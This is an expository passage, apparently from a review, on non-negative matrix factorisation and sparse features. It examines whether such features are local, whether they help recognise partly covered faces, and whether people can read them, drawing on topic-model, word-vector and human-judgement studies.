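Like an image patch, each text uses few of the available features. The 1999 study that made NMF known for finding parts of faces also applied it to encyclopaedia articles. The researchers counted how often each word appeared in each article, so V had one row per word and one column per article. They then learned 200 features. Each feature is a list of word weights, and the words with the largest weights suggest a topic.

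The factorisation represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining a feature containing "supreme" and "court" with one containing "president" and "congress". Vector quantisation would have had to represent the article with a single feature, and PCA would have used all the features, some with negative weights.

The word "lead" had a large weight in two features. One also contained "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other "person", "rules" and "law". NMF has no information about meaning, but an article about metals contains many other words that fit the first feature, so that feature gets a large coefficient and accounts for "lead" as well. In an article about government, the second feature accounts for "lead".

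Separating the two senses of "lead" requires features that overlap, because strict orthogonality would force the word to go with either the metals or the law. Discouraging overlap gave local features on the ORL faces, but forbidding it entirely on text would lose this useful separation of senses.

NMF produced these topics without an added sparseness constraint. The evidence that the features are readable consists of examples the researchers chose from the 200 features. These examples show that NMF can find recognisable topics, but independent judges would need to assess whether most of the features make sense to other people.

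### When features multiply instead of adding

Adding up topics seems reasonable for word counts, but it may be wrong for other data. A drug that doubles the activity of every gene it affects adds 100 to a gene with a count of 100 and 5 to a gene with a count of 5. Weine and colleagues developed a form of NMF that can represent such multiplicative effects.

They start from Poisson NMF, the usual version for counts. It treats each count as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and takes the expected count from WH. Fitting it amounts to minimising the alternative error measure that local NMF also uses. The new model connects the expected count λ to WH through a shifted logarithm:

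α log(1 + λ/c) = WH, where α is the larger of 1 and c

The logarithm and the division apply to each entry separately. All entries of W and H remain non-negative, and the analyst chooses the positive constant c. If one feature alone would give an expected count of a, and another alone would give b, the formula implies that together they give

a + b + ab/c

When c is very large, the last term becomes negligible and the features add, as in standard Poisson NMF. At c = 1, a treatment feature that alone would give a gene an expected count of 1 raises a baseline of 100 to 201 and a baseline of 5 to 11. The same feature value roughly doubles both counts, whereas an additive feature would need very different values for the two genes to produce these increases.

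A data set on breast cancer cells is a fairly good test, because the treatment of each sample is known. Some of the 41 samples received retinoic acid, some a growth factor called TGF-β, some both and some neither. Weine and colleagues learned three features from the counts for 16,733 genes. With c = 1, one feature was a baseline present in all the samples, and the other two represented the two treatments. Samples that had received both treatments had all three features.

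Standard Poisson NMF also distinguished the treatments, but it mixed the baseline into all three features. The feature for untreated cells became weaker in samples with one treatment and almost vanished in those with both. The two treatment features were also very alike, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across genes, compared with 0.67 at c = 1. Their largest values were mostly for genes highly active in every sample, whereas at c = 1 the top two genes in the retinoic acid feature code for the main enzymes that break down retinoic acid in humans.

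Weine and colleagues measured sparseness with Hoyer's formula on this data set and two others, for values of c from 0.001 to 1,000 and for the standard model. On all three, larger values of c gave sparser features and coefficients, but the features were also more strongly correlated. The standard model was therefore sparser than the model with c = 1, although its features were harder to tell apart and less specific to the treatments.

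Part of this sparseness probably comes from the data's uneven scale. An additive feature that represents a doubling has to give its largest values to the genes that were already most active, and Hoyer's formula scores such a lopsided list as sparse. Weine and colleagues prove a related limit. For large matrices, the sparseness of a feature plus that of its coefficients cannot exceed about

2 × (1 − (w/p)^¼)

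Here p is the largest entry of the matrix that WH represents, divided by its average entry, and w is the feature's share of the matrix total. If w is 0.1, the limit is 1.89 when p is 10,000 and 1.64 when p is 100. They also prove that, for the same expected counts, lowering c never raises p, so it never raises this limit. This helps explain the trend, though it doesn't determine how sparse a fitted model will be.

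The clean baseline at c = 1 may be partly due to how the algorithm is initialised. Weine and colleagues first fit a single feature and then add the others at small values, partly to encourage a baseline. For any c, when every treated sample also uses the baseline, some of the baseline can move into a treatment feature without changing WH, just as the torso in Swimmer can move into the limbs. The standard model was initialised in the same way and still lost its baseline, so initialisation cannot fully explain the result.

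### Clusters and layers in news articles

The difference is easier to see in 2,127 BBC news articles, which Weine and colleagues described with ten features. Standard Poisson NMF gave most articles a large coefficient on only one or two features. It divided the sports articles into three groups, roughly rugby, football and other sports. With c = 0.001, nearly all the sports articles shared one feature, and others were layered on top of it, including one for football. (The results for c = 1 looked much like the standard ones.)

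The football feature also appeared outside the sports pages. The politics article in which it was strongest was about a controversial remark by Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, and mentioned an earlier controversy over Boris Johnson's comments about Liverpool fans. The standard model's football feature appeared only in sports articles, so it did not capture this connection.

The layered model also produced features that were harder to read. One had "olympic" and "athlete" among its top words, along with "music", "hip" and "hop". Weine and colleagues suggest that multiplication causes this, because multiplying a large number changes it more than multiplying a small one. The feature therefore mainly raises the sports words in an article about sport and the music words in an article about music. Unlike the two encyclopaedia features that separated the senses of one word, this feature covers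 two subjects, so to interpret it a reader needs to know which other features the article uses.

Data from mouse pancreas cells showed the same trade-off. The standard model gave each cell type one or two features of its own, which is convenient for sorting cells. With c = 1, related cell types shared features, and the effects of two treatments were easier to separate from cell type. Weine and colleagues consider the less sparse results arguably more parts-based in these examples, though they expect sparseness to help when all else is equal.

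Which constraint is useful therefore depends on how the data are composed. Sparse coefficients suit image patches and articles that each contain only a few of many possible features. On aligned faces, where every image has the same parts, sparse features are better for isolating small regions. In the cancer data, a sparseness constraint on every row of coefficients would rule out the baseline feature, because all 41 samples use it. Analysts often can't know how their data are composed beforehand. For counts, Weine and colleagues recommend fitting both the standard model and one with a smaller c, such as 1, and comparing the results.

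## Whether sparse features are local, and whether they help recognition

Researchers often defend sparse image features by claiming that they are local and that local features are more useful than global ones. Sparseness alone can't guarantee that features are local, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. In 2009, Jenatton and colleagues examined both claims using structured sparse PCA, which does guarantee compact features. They compared it with a method that is only sparse, counting how many people each one identified.

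### A penalty that leaves a box

Structured sparse PCA allows entries of either sign, like ordinary sparse PCA, but penalises groups of pixels instead of single pixels. Each group is a half-plane: cut the pixel grid along a vertical or horizontal line, and the pixels on either side of the cut form a group. If every pixel counts equally, the penalty on a feature w is

Ω(w) = Σ_G √(Σ_{i in G} wᵢ²)

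where G runs over all the groups. Each term is the length of the part of the feature that lies in one group. The length, unlike its square, rises steeply from zero, so the best fit often has some terms at exactly zero, just as the ℓ1 penalty sets some single entries to zero. When a group's term is zero, every pixel in that half-plane is blank.

A grid of 5 by 5 pixels has four vertical and four horizontal cuts, and therefore 16 groups. Suppose the fit blanks the leftmost column, the two rightmost columns, the top two rows and the bottom row. Four pixels remain:

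```
. . . . .
. . . . .
. # # . .
. # # . .
. . . . .
```

Blanking other half-planes also leaves a rectangle (or nothing), because the surviving pixels always lie between two vertical cuts and two horizontal ones.

The structured penalty is also lower for neighbouring pixels than for distant ones. A feature with two pixels of value 1 and the rest zero has an ℓ1 penalty of 2 wherever the two pixels are. If they are side by side, two half-planes contain one of them and seven contain both, so the structured penalty is 2 + 7√2, or about 11.9. If they are in opposite corners, each of the 16 half-planes contains exactly one, and the structured penalty is 16. No half-plane is blank in that case, so the allowed region is the whole grid.

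Jenatton and colleagues add diagonal cuts, which allow other convex shapes. They found that the plain sum of lengths did not make the features sparse enough, so they add up the square roots of the lengths and square the total. In the two-pixel example, the penalty for opposite corners is then 2.4 times the penalty for neighbours, instead of 1.3 times. However, this makes the search for the features non-convex, even with the coefficients fixed. A cap on the length of each feature's row of coefficients stops the method from lowering the penalty by rescaling.

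### Sunglasses and scarves

The researchers tested the method on the AR database, which has 2,600 photographs of 50 women and 50 men. Each person appears in 14 photographs with an uncovered face and in 12 with sunglasses or a scarf. They reduced the images from 165 by 120 pixels to 38 by 27 and displayed 36 features from each method.

NMF's features were sparse but scattered over the face. The structured method produced convex regions, some of which matched the eyes or the mouth. It also produced mirror-image pairs of features that captured light from the left and from the right. A few of its features look non-convex, with bright patches in two opposite corners, but Bach and colleagues explain that the region between the patches holds nonzero values too small to see.

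The NMF result is direct evidence against the claim that sparse features are local, although the researchers judged it by eye. The same method gave compact regions on the CBCL faces, so whether sparse features are local depends on the photographs. The penalty forced the structured features to be convex. Their positions are more informative than their shape, because the penalty contains no information about eyes or mouths.

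For the recognition test, Jenatton and colleagues learned between 10 and 70 features from the uncovered faces only. They computed coefficients for all the photographs and identified each covered face by its nearest neighbours, the uncovered faces with the most similar coefficients. Because the results depend on the random starting point, they ran each method 20 times and kept the run that best classified a held-out set of uncovered faces.

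Structured sparse PCA recognised more of the covered faces than PCA, NMF, ordinary sparse PCA or a direct comparison of pixels. Ordinary sparse PCA performed poorly. The researchers published the results only as curves, and say they weren't trying to match the best face recognition of the time. Comparing the two sparse methods still shows unusually clearly the effect of a penalty that takes account of position, because that is the main difference between them.

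They credit the result to the local features. This is plausible, but some of the benefit may come from having fewer possible supports, whatever their shape. In one variant, the features had to share ten supports, so several features could describe the same region in different ways. Sharing supports also seemed to help ordinary sparse PCA, even though it doesn't require the supports to be local.

The method also did well on data where its features could be checked against independent knowledge. Jenatton and colleagues applied it to 12,000 successive positions of a complex of two proteins, one of them from the anthrax bacterium, and required each feature to be a compact region in space. The three features matched substructures already known to be stable, including the interface where the proteins bind. This match is better evidence that the method finds true parts than a face feature that looks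 like an eye, though it comes from a single complex.

### What a covered region does to the coefficients

Suppose the features are orthogonal and have length 1. Each coefficient is then the dot product of its feature and the photograph. If sunglasses change some of the pixels, the coefficient changes by the sum of those changes, each multiplied by the feature's value at that pixel. A mouth feature's coefficient stays the same because the feature is zero at the eyes, but the coefficients of global features all change because those features have some weight there.

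Suppose a 10 by 10 image is divided into quarters. Four local features each cover one quarter, with the value 0.2 at its 25 pixels. Four global features have the value 0.1 or −0.1 at every pixel: one is positive throughout, one only in the top half, one only in the left half, and one only in two diagonally opposite quarters. If an object covers one quarter and brightens every pixel there by 1, one local coefficient changes by 5 and the other three don't change, while all four global coefficients change by 2.5.

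The local features confine the damage, but that doesn't necessarily improve recognition. The patch moves the face by 5 with either set, measured by the usual straight-line distance between two lists of coefficients (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The two sets can build exactly the same images, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses this distance will give the same answers with both. If the distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, the patch moves the face by 5 with the local features and 10 with the global ones. A classifier that discards the most damaged coefficient does better still with the local features, because the other three are intact.

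So locality helps when the classifier uses it, or when the local features also span a different set of images. *Occlusion invariant face recognition using selective LNMF basis images* is an example of the first case. Its method checks each patch of the photograph for anything covering the face, then recognises the face with selected local NMF features.

Zhou, Wagner and colleagues (2009), in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields*, agree that covering part of a face is less likely to corrupt local features than global ones. But they warn that using only a few local features can discard redundant information, which a program needs to detect and correct large errors.

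### White patches on the ORL photographs

Li and colleagues had earlier tested their local NMF on the ORL photographs, using five photographs of each person for training and five for testing, with 25 to 121 features. On uncovered faces, local NMF did slightly better than PCA, and plain NMF did much worse than both. They then put a white patch on each test photograph, from 10 by 10 up to 60 by 60 pixels, or roughly 1% to 35% of the image. PCA did best with small patches and local NMF with large ones. These results, too, are available only as curves.

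The best-performing method changes as the patches grow, which fits the argument about damage. The result on uncovered faces needs another explanation, because PCA and plain NMF both gave global features on these photographs but performed very differently. The reason may be that NMF features can overlap heavily. If two features are nearly identical, faces built from either one look almost the same, but their coefficients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are far apart. PCA's orthogonality and local NMF's penalty on overlap both help prevent this. Local NMF may therefore have beaten plain NMF partly because distances between its coefficients better reflected differences between faces.

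Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Effective Representation Using ICA for Face Recognition Robust to Local Distortion*, repeated the patch test on the same collection with patches of 10, 20 and 30 pixels a side. They compared PCA, two forms of ICA, local NMF, another method for local features, and their own method. Their method starts from the form of ICA that gives fairly local features, then strengthens large pixel values relative to small ones, which removes much of the faint weight elsewhere in the image. Their method and local NMF were the most accurate on covered faces, especially with larger patches, and their method did better than local NMF.

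Kim and colleagues suggest that their method led because its features concentrated on eyes, eyebrows, noses and lips, whereas some local NMF features lay on the cheek, forehead or jaw, which help little in identifying a person. Their method stayed ahead under three distance measures, so the choice of measure can't account for its lead. If they are right, a feature's position matters as well as its compactness.

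Making features more compact may also help when nothing covers the face. In *A Novel Spatially Confined Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for Face Recognition*, Neo, Teoh and Ngo took ordinary NMF features, kept a blob around the brightest pixels of each and set the rest to zero. On two collections, these trimmed features were best at verification (deciding whether a photograph shows the person it is supposed to show), followed by local NMF and then plain NMF. The test on one of them, a Korean collection, is weak because it has ten photographs per person and the researchers used seven for training and seven for testing, so at least four of the test photographs of each person in the training set were also training photographs.

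### Parts cut out by hand

The most detailed later comparison is less favourable to sparseness. In *Occluded Image Object Recognition using Localized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods*, Bajla, Soukup and Štolc ensured that their features were parts by outlining the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth by hand in every training photograph, treating the rest of the image as a fifth part, and running a separate factorisation on each. They compared these features with those from plain NMF and from a method that controls the features' sparseness as Hoyer's does but allows negative coefficients.

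The experiments used 370 ORL photographs and 450 from the Yale B collection, which show only ten people. The images were cropped tightly and shifted so that the facial parts lined up. In each test photograph, either eye, the nose or the mouth was blacked out. The table gives the percentage of faces recognised with 250 features, averaged over the four coverings. For the "masked" columns, the program was given the covering's position and blanked the same pixels in every training photograph before comparing.

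| Features | ORL, uncovered | ORL, black patch | ORL, masked | Yale B, uncovered | Yale B, black patch | Yale B, masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain NMF | 80.5 | 34.6 | 80.1 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 86.3 |
| Hoyer-type sparseness | 77.7 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 43.9 | 76.9 |
| Hand-cut parts | 73.8 | 52.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| None (pixels compared directly) | 81.3 | 26.5 | – | 80.2 | 45.2 | – |

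The Hoyer-type method came last of the three factorisations under black patches on both collections. Hand-cut parts did best on ORL, but plain NMF beat them on Yale B. With only 25 features, hand-cut parts led on both, though by one percentage point on Yale B. The test favoured hand-cut parts because each patch covered one of the regions the researchers used to define them. Real sunglasses cover both eyes and some of the nose, and when both eyes were blacked out, recognition with hand-cut parts was 31% on ORL and 26% on Yale B.

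Recognition depended far more on knowing where the face was covered than on the choice of features. When the covered area was masked, every method recognised almost as many covered faces as uncovered ones. Bajla and colleagues point out that masking takes a lot of computation, because the program has to process all the training photographs again for each new face, and that it requires a reliable way to find the covering first.

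Bajla and colleagues also found that cropping and aligning the ORL photographs changed which method did better. On the original images, which include background, the Hoyer-type method recognised 89.9% of the faces with black patches and plain NMF 82.1%. After cropping and alignment, these figures fell to 23.9% and 34.6%. They conclude that the classifiers had relied heavily on the background. Cropping also makes each patch a larger share of the image, which must explain some of the fall. Either way, small differences between methods on uncropped ORL photographs are weak evidence about facial features.

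Bajla and colleagues conclude from their own and earlier experiments that neither local nor sparse features are necessarily parts, and that features described as parts don't guarantee good recognition of covered faces. They draw on Spratling (2006), who found that some NMF features roughly matched parts of the face while others were arbitrary compact blobs. Spratling argued that the eyes, nose and mouth recur together in almost the same pattern across the training images, so the division into smaller pieces comes from the algorithm's constraints rather than the data.

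### Whole photographs as features

Another line of work dropped local features altogether and made the coefficients sparse. The features are simply the training photographs, all of them global. The program rebuilds a new face as

face = Σ (coefficient × training photograph) + error

with an ℓ1 penalty on both the coefficients and the error. Ideally, the non-zero coefficients fall on photographs of the right person, and the error image absorbs whatever covers the face. Zhou and colleagues report that this approach recognised over 90% of faces in the Yale B collection even with 70% of the pixels corrupted at random, or with a block covering 40% of the image. The method assumes well-aligned frontal photographs.

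The method did worse with real coverings, recognising 87% of people in sunglasses and 59.5% of those in scarves on the AR photographs. Its penalty on the error does not depend on where the covered pixels are, although a scarf covers one continuous region. Dividing the image into blocks and handling each separately raised the figures to 97.5% and 93.5%. Zhou and colleagues instead assume that a pixel is more likely to be covered if its neighbours are. On the Extended Yale B photographs, this kept recognition rates high when artificial coverings hid up to 80% of the face.

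Adding information about the pixel grid therefore improved both structured sparse PCA, which applies it to the features, and this method, which applies it to the errors. *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression*, a November 2025 paper, also models the covering as a structured error. It reports 99.4% accuracy on AR for faces with sunglasses and 96.1% for faces with scarves, and finds that methods based on sparse coefficients alone still lose much of their accuracy on scarves.

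### Accuracy and readability

Most of these experiments are now of historical interest, because current face recognition systems use deep neural networks trained on large collections of photographs. Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2020), in *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion*, report that accuracy has improved substantially but that covered faces remain difficult, partly because nobody can collect training photographs of every covering. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, note that searches of a face database are highly accurate when the search photograph and the database photograph are both of mugshot quality. Wrongful arrests have raised doubts about searches with poorer images, such as frames from surveillance video.

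Better recognition with sparse or local features is not evidence that people can interpret those features. *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* reports that once the coefficients are sparse, random projections of a face work almost as well as PCA features. A random projection replaces the learned features with random numbers, which look like static when displayed as pictures. Anyone can name the region that each hand-cut part covers, but on the aligned Yale B photographs with 250 features, the hand-cut parts recognised fewer people than plain NMF, whether or not anything covered the face.

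## Whether people can read and check sparse features more easily

People usually argue that sparse features are readable because a reader has fewer numbers to look at, the features don't cancel one another, and a wrong interpretation is easier to catch. The second reason depends more on non-negativity than on sparseness. Researchers often impose both, so when they test the features on people, it is hard to tell which one helped.

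### The argument in numbers

Suppose a hospital's records score eight symptoms, and one learned feature has the value 2 for fever, 1 for cough and 0 for the other six. For a patient with a coefficient of 3, the feature adds 6 to the fever score and 3 to the cough score. A reader has to multiply only two values by the coefficient to work this out, instead of eight for a feature with no zeros.

It is less clear that sparseness saves readers effort when the features are pictures. A whole-face prototype has 361 non-zero pixels, but people don't read them one at a time. Readers may also have to combine more features when each one is smaller, as in Gillis's runs on 810 faces.

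Signed features, like those of PCA, can cancel. For example, if one feature adds (30, 4) to the brightness of two pixels and another adds (−25, 5), the reconstruction is (5, 9). The non-negative features (3, 4) and (2, 5) give the same total. When all features are non-negative, a feature that adds 4 to a pixel guarantees that the reconstruction is at least 4 there.

Non-negativity prevents features from cancelling each other, even when they are dense, as prototypes are. Sparseness alone only reduces cancellation. If 49 signed features each covered 36 of the 361 pixels at random, about five would still overlap at a typical pixel, compared with all 49 if the features were dense.

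Sparseness helps more with checking features than with reading them. Suppose an analyst labels a feature "glasses". Of 2,429 photographs, 220 have a non-zero coefficient for the feature, 200 show someone wearing glasses, and 180 do both. The label is wrong for 40 of the 220 photographs with a non-zero coefficient, and the feature misses 20 of the 200 with glasses. If every photograph had a non-zero coefficient, the analyst would have to choose a cut-off before counting these mistakes.

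An analyst can check the pixels in a similar way. If the feature covers only 30 pixels around the eyes, putting on glasses should leave the other 331 nearly unchanged. The analyst can test this by comparing two photographs of the same person, with and without glasses. The test needs photographs because, in the model, the feature doesn't change those 331 pixels by definition. Dense features can be tested too. For example, a feature for light from the left should have large coefficients in photographs lit from that side. But a feature with many zeros gives the analyst more predictions to test.

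*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) adds an argument from psychology. People asked to describe something in experiments usually list a few characteristic properties. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Sparse, non-negative coefficients fit this way of describing things. However, the argument concerns how people describe things they already know, while an analyst has to make sense of features that nobody has named.

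### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test of whether people can make sense of a learned topic. They shuffled the topic's five most probable words with an "intruder" and asked people to find it. In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick "apple". When a topic's words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The intruder was improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so that it didn't stand out merely as a rare word.

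The researchers tested three topic models, which are statistical models related to NMF that describe each document as a mixture of topics. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 newspaper articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers answered each question. One topic's top words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", but seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder.

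A second test examined the coefficients. Workers read the title and opening of an article and saw four topics, three with large coefficients for that article and one with a small coefficient. They had to find the one that didn't belong. Their choices matched the model's coefficients well for the article "Lindy Hop", a dance, but not for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. An item that needs only one or two features may therefore be easier to interpret for reasons that have little to do with the method.

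Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted unseen documents better tended to have topics that people found less coherent. The model that predicted best in most cases had the least coherent topics. They did not vary sparseness, but their result means that a good fit is not evidence of readability. Likewise, a sparseness constraint increases reconstruction error, but this does not show that its features are harder to read.

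### Sparse and dense word features

Most later tests use word vectors, also called word embeddings. A program learns a list of perhaps 300 numbers for each word from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. GloVe and word2vec are two well-known sets. The individual numbers in a vector rarely mean anything to a reader, so researchers factorise the vectors with sparse coefficients. The items are words, and judges interpret a feature by looking at the words with the largest coefficients on it.

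In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used the intrusion test to evaluate non-negative sparse embedding, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as factorising a table of how often words occur together. Later papers cite the study as evidence that sparseness makes word features more readable. But the method also forbids negative values, so comparing it with ordinary dense vectors cannot show which constraint was responsible.

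Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, came closer to isolating the effect of sparseness. They put an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients but allowed negative values. They tested 25 features from each of four sets of dense vectors, before and after making the vectors sparse. For each question, three judges tried to pick out an intruder shown with a feature's top four words. They found it in 57% of the questions for the dense vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

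The new vectors were sparser but also had 10 to 20 times as many features as the old ones, which makes "more than 90% sparse" less impressive than it sounds. The sparse version of GloVe had 3,000 features and 91% zeros, so an average word still used about 270 features, compared with 300 before. In another of the four sets, the average rose from 48 to about 67. The list of words belonging to each feature became much shorter, but the description of a single word mostly did not.

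Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE, an autoencoder whose hidden units take values from 0 to 1. One penalty keeps each unit's average activity low. Another pushes values towards 0 or 1, because a unit could otherwise reach the target average by being weakly active for every word. They compared 1,000 SPINE features with the original vectors and with 1,000 non-negative features from Faruqui and colleagues' method. The questions covered 300 randomly chosen features from each set of 1,000 and all 300 features of the original vectors. Three paid workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

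| Comparison | Intruders found | Negative values | Number of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faruqui and colleagues: dense against sparse | 57% against 71% | Allowed in both | 10 to 20 times more in the sparse version |
| Subramanian and colleagues: original against sparse coding | GloVe 23% against 28%; word2vec 26% against 42% | Forbidden only in sparse coding | 300 against 1,000 |
| Subramanian and colleagues: original against SPINE | GloVe 23% against 68%; word2vec 26% against 75% | Forbidden only in SPINE | 300 against 1,000 |
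| Subramanian and colleagues: sparse coding against SPINE | GloVe 28% against 68%; word2vec 42% against 75% | Forbidden in both | 1,000 in both |

None of these comparisons varies sparseness alone. The last row fits least well with the claim that sparse features are readable, because both methods produce the same number of sparse, non-negative features, yet people found far more intruders with one than with the other. Subramanian and colleagues credit the neural network, which can transform the vectors in ways that a matrix factorisation cannot. Tuning may also have contributed. They chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well a feature's top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on a word-similarity task.

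The number of features also affects readability. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE became more readable with 2,000 or more features and less readable with 500. They point out that one feature per word would be perfectly readable, although much less useful for other tasks. Part of Faruqui and colleagues' 14-point gain may therefore come from having more features. In topic models, however, Chang and colleagues found that topics tended to be less coherent when there were more of them, so the effect does not hold across methods.

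Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Dense vectors scored 57% in the study by Faruqui and colleagues and 23% to 26% in the one by Subramanian and colleagues, a larger gap than the first study found between dense and sparse vectors. The first study tested the features with the highest variance, while the second drew from all features. The studies also used different starting vectors and different judges.

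Agreement among judges can also mislead. On the original GloVe features, all three workers chose the same word in 22% of the questions, compared with the 4% expected from random guessing, but the majority answer was right in only 23% of cases. The workers apparently saw patterns in the words, but usually not the one the feature had captured.

### What the intrusion test leaves out

Judges in these tests see only a feature's top four or five words, whether it has 50 non-zero entries or 15,000. The tests therefore do not measure the benefit of having fewer entries to read. A feature could pass with four coherent words at the top and a thousand unrelated ones below them.

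Showing only the top words may also underrate dense vectors, because a signed feature has two ends and the negative end might be the readable one. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) recombined the numbers in word2vec vectors using independent component analysis (ICA) and asked three people to find the intruders, testing each end separately. The ICA features were more readable than the original ones, but usually in only one direction. ICA allows negative values and adds no sparseness penalty, but it looks for coefficients that depart from a bell curve, which often means many small values and a few large ones. The result therefore does not rule out a benefit from sparseness.

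Labels can also help people. *Word Equations* (2020) labels each feature of a sparse word vector with a word. When people saw the label as a hint, they found significantly more intruders than with an unlabelled sparse-coding method (p = 0.00055). Both methods are sparse, so sparseness itself cannot explain the difference.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the test for being expensive and giving only a yes-or-no result for each feature. It proposes an automatic score based on word categories that people have compiled. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) keeps human judges but lets them mark each word as plus, minus or uncertain, so that they can report hesitation or say that all the words fit. The 2022 ICA study also gave the test to the language model GPT-3.5, and the model's results agreed with the human judges'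 results. Using a language model makes testing cheaper, but people may not be able to decode every feature that the model can.

Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, made word vectors sparser and found that this does not necessarily reduce their performance. Performance does not measure how easily people can read the vectors, however. The next section covers human tests of features taken from neural networks.

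### Features learned from people's own judgements

Another approach learns features from people's judgements of similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In 2020, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues used a model called SPoSE to learn sparse, non-negative features of everyday objects from these choices.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, published a more general method in May 2026. They first turn the choices into a table of similarities, S. If people saw a pair of objects in eight triplets and kept the two together in six, the similarity is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7, where the added constants stop a few answers from producing extreme values. The method then looks for a single non-negative matrix W such that

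S ≈ WWᵀ

Each row of W gives one object's value for each feature. The similarity of two objects is found by multiplying their values for each feature and adding the products. With features for "animal" and "round", a dog might have the values (1, 0), a cow (1, 0.1) and a ball (0, 1). The dog and cow have a similarity of 1, the cow and ball 0.1, and the dog and ball 0, so the ball is the odd one out. Features can only add to a similarity.

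The researchers applied this to 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. They hid some of the similarities and chose the number of features that best predicted the hidden ones. This gave 35 features, while the published SPoSE model has 66. On choices that neither model had seen, the new model was right 63.97% of the time and SPoSE 64.12%. Guessing would be right 33.33% of the time. People agree on repeated triplets only 67.67% of the time, so both models are close to the limit.

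These numbers show that the features capture what people respond to when they compare objects, but not which set is easier for people to read, since the sets of 35 and 66 features predict nearly the same choices. The new method also has no separate sparseness penalty. Its zeros come from non-negativity, as in plain NMF.

Mahner and colleagues judge how readable each feature is by looking at the items with the largest values on it. In one set of animal pictures, for example, the features separated birds from insects. They also applied the method to word associations, where the features predicted other people's ratings of the same words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. These correlations are outside evidence that the features are not arbitrary, but features can predict ratings without anyone understanding them.

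They also warn that with too many features, the extra ones can fit noise and may still look meaningful. This is a problem for every test based on coherent top items. A reader could confidently name such a feature and then find that it disappears in new data, and intrusion tests would not catch the mistake. Refitting can catch some of these mistakes, and the features here were fairly stable, with an average reliability above 0.82 on every data set over 30 random starts.

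### Simple models and better decisions

People who understand a feature may still not use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this for simple models in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added the results.

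The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight facts and, for the apartments in the main comparisons, the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

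People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, both in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and in a repeat with 750 other people and lower prices. This result directly supports the claim that fewer entries make it easier to work out what a model does.

It did not lead them to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights, although accepting the predictions would have made their price estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

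Having fewer inputs seemed to help when people could see the weights. In an analysis not planned in advance, the group that saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The two-input group did better, but so did the people who saw no weights.

The most surprising result is that people who saw the model's weights corrected a mistaken prediction less than people who didn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one. People who saw that weight had the information they needed to spot the problem.

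Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't almost disappeared.

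These experiments weaken the argument that sparse features are safer because a reader can check them, since people may not check a feature even when they can. The experiments did not test matrix factorisation directly. Their inputs were familiar facts rather than learned features, and they compared two facts with eight, not 19 pixels with 169. The participants were members of the public pricing a dozen apartments, not analysts with time to study a result. Still, the experiments were large and randomised and measured what people did, and most claims about readable features lack such evidence.

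### What a short list of weights can hide

In *Finding Rule-Interpretable Non-Negative Data Representation*, Mihelčić and Miettinen (2022) offer another argument that sparseness "is not enough". A list of weights shows which variables matter to a feature, but not the range of values they take. Suppose a feature of medical records has large weights for age and blood pressure and zeros elsewhere. A doctor can see that those two variables matter, but not whether the feature describes people over 60 or over 80. A rule such as "aged 60 to 75 with blood pressure above 140" would give the ranges.

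The method therefore ties each feature to rules. It assigns an item to a feature if the item's coefficient for that feature is at least half its largest coefficient. A patient with coefficients of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 belongs to the first two features but not to the third. A penalty then favours factorisations in which the patients assigned to a feature match those described by some of the rules. The argument is convincing for tables of measurements, where a doctor may need a threshold to act. It matters less for pictures, because a reader can see each pixel's position and brightness.

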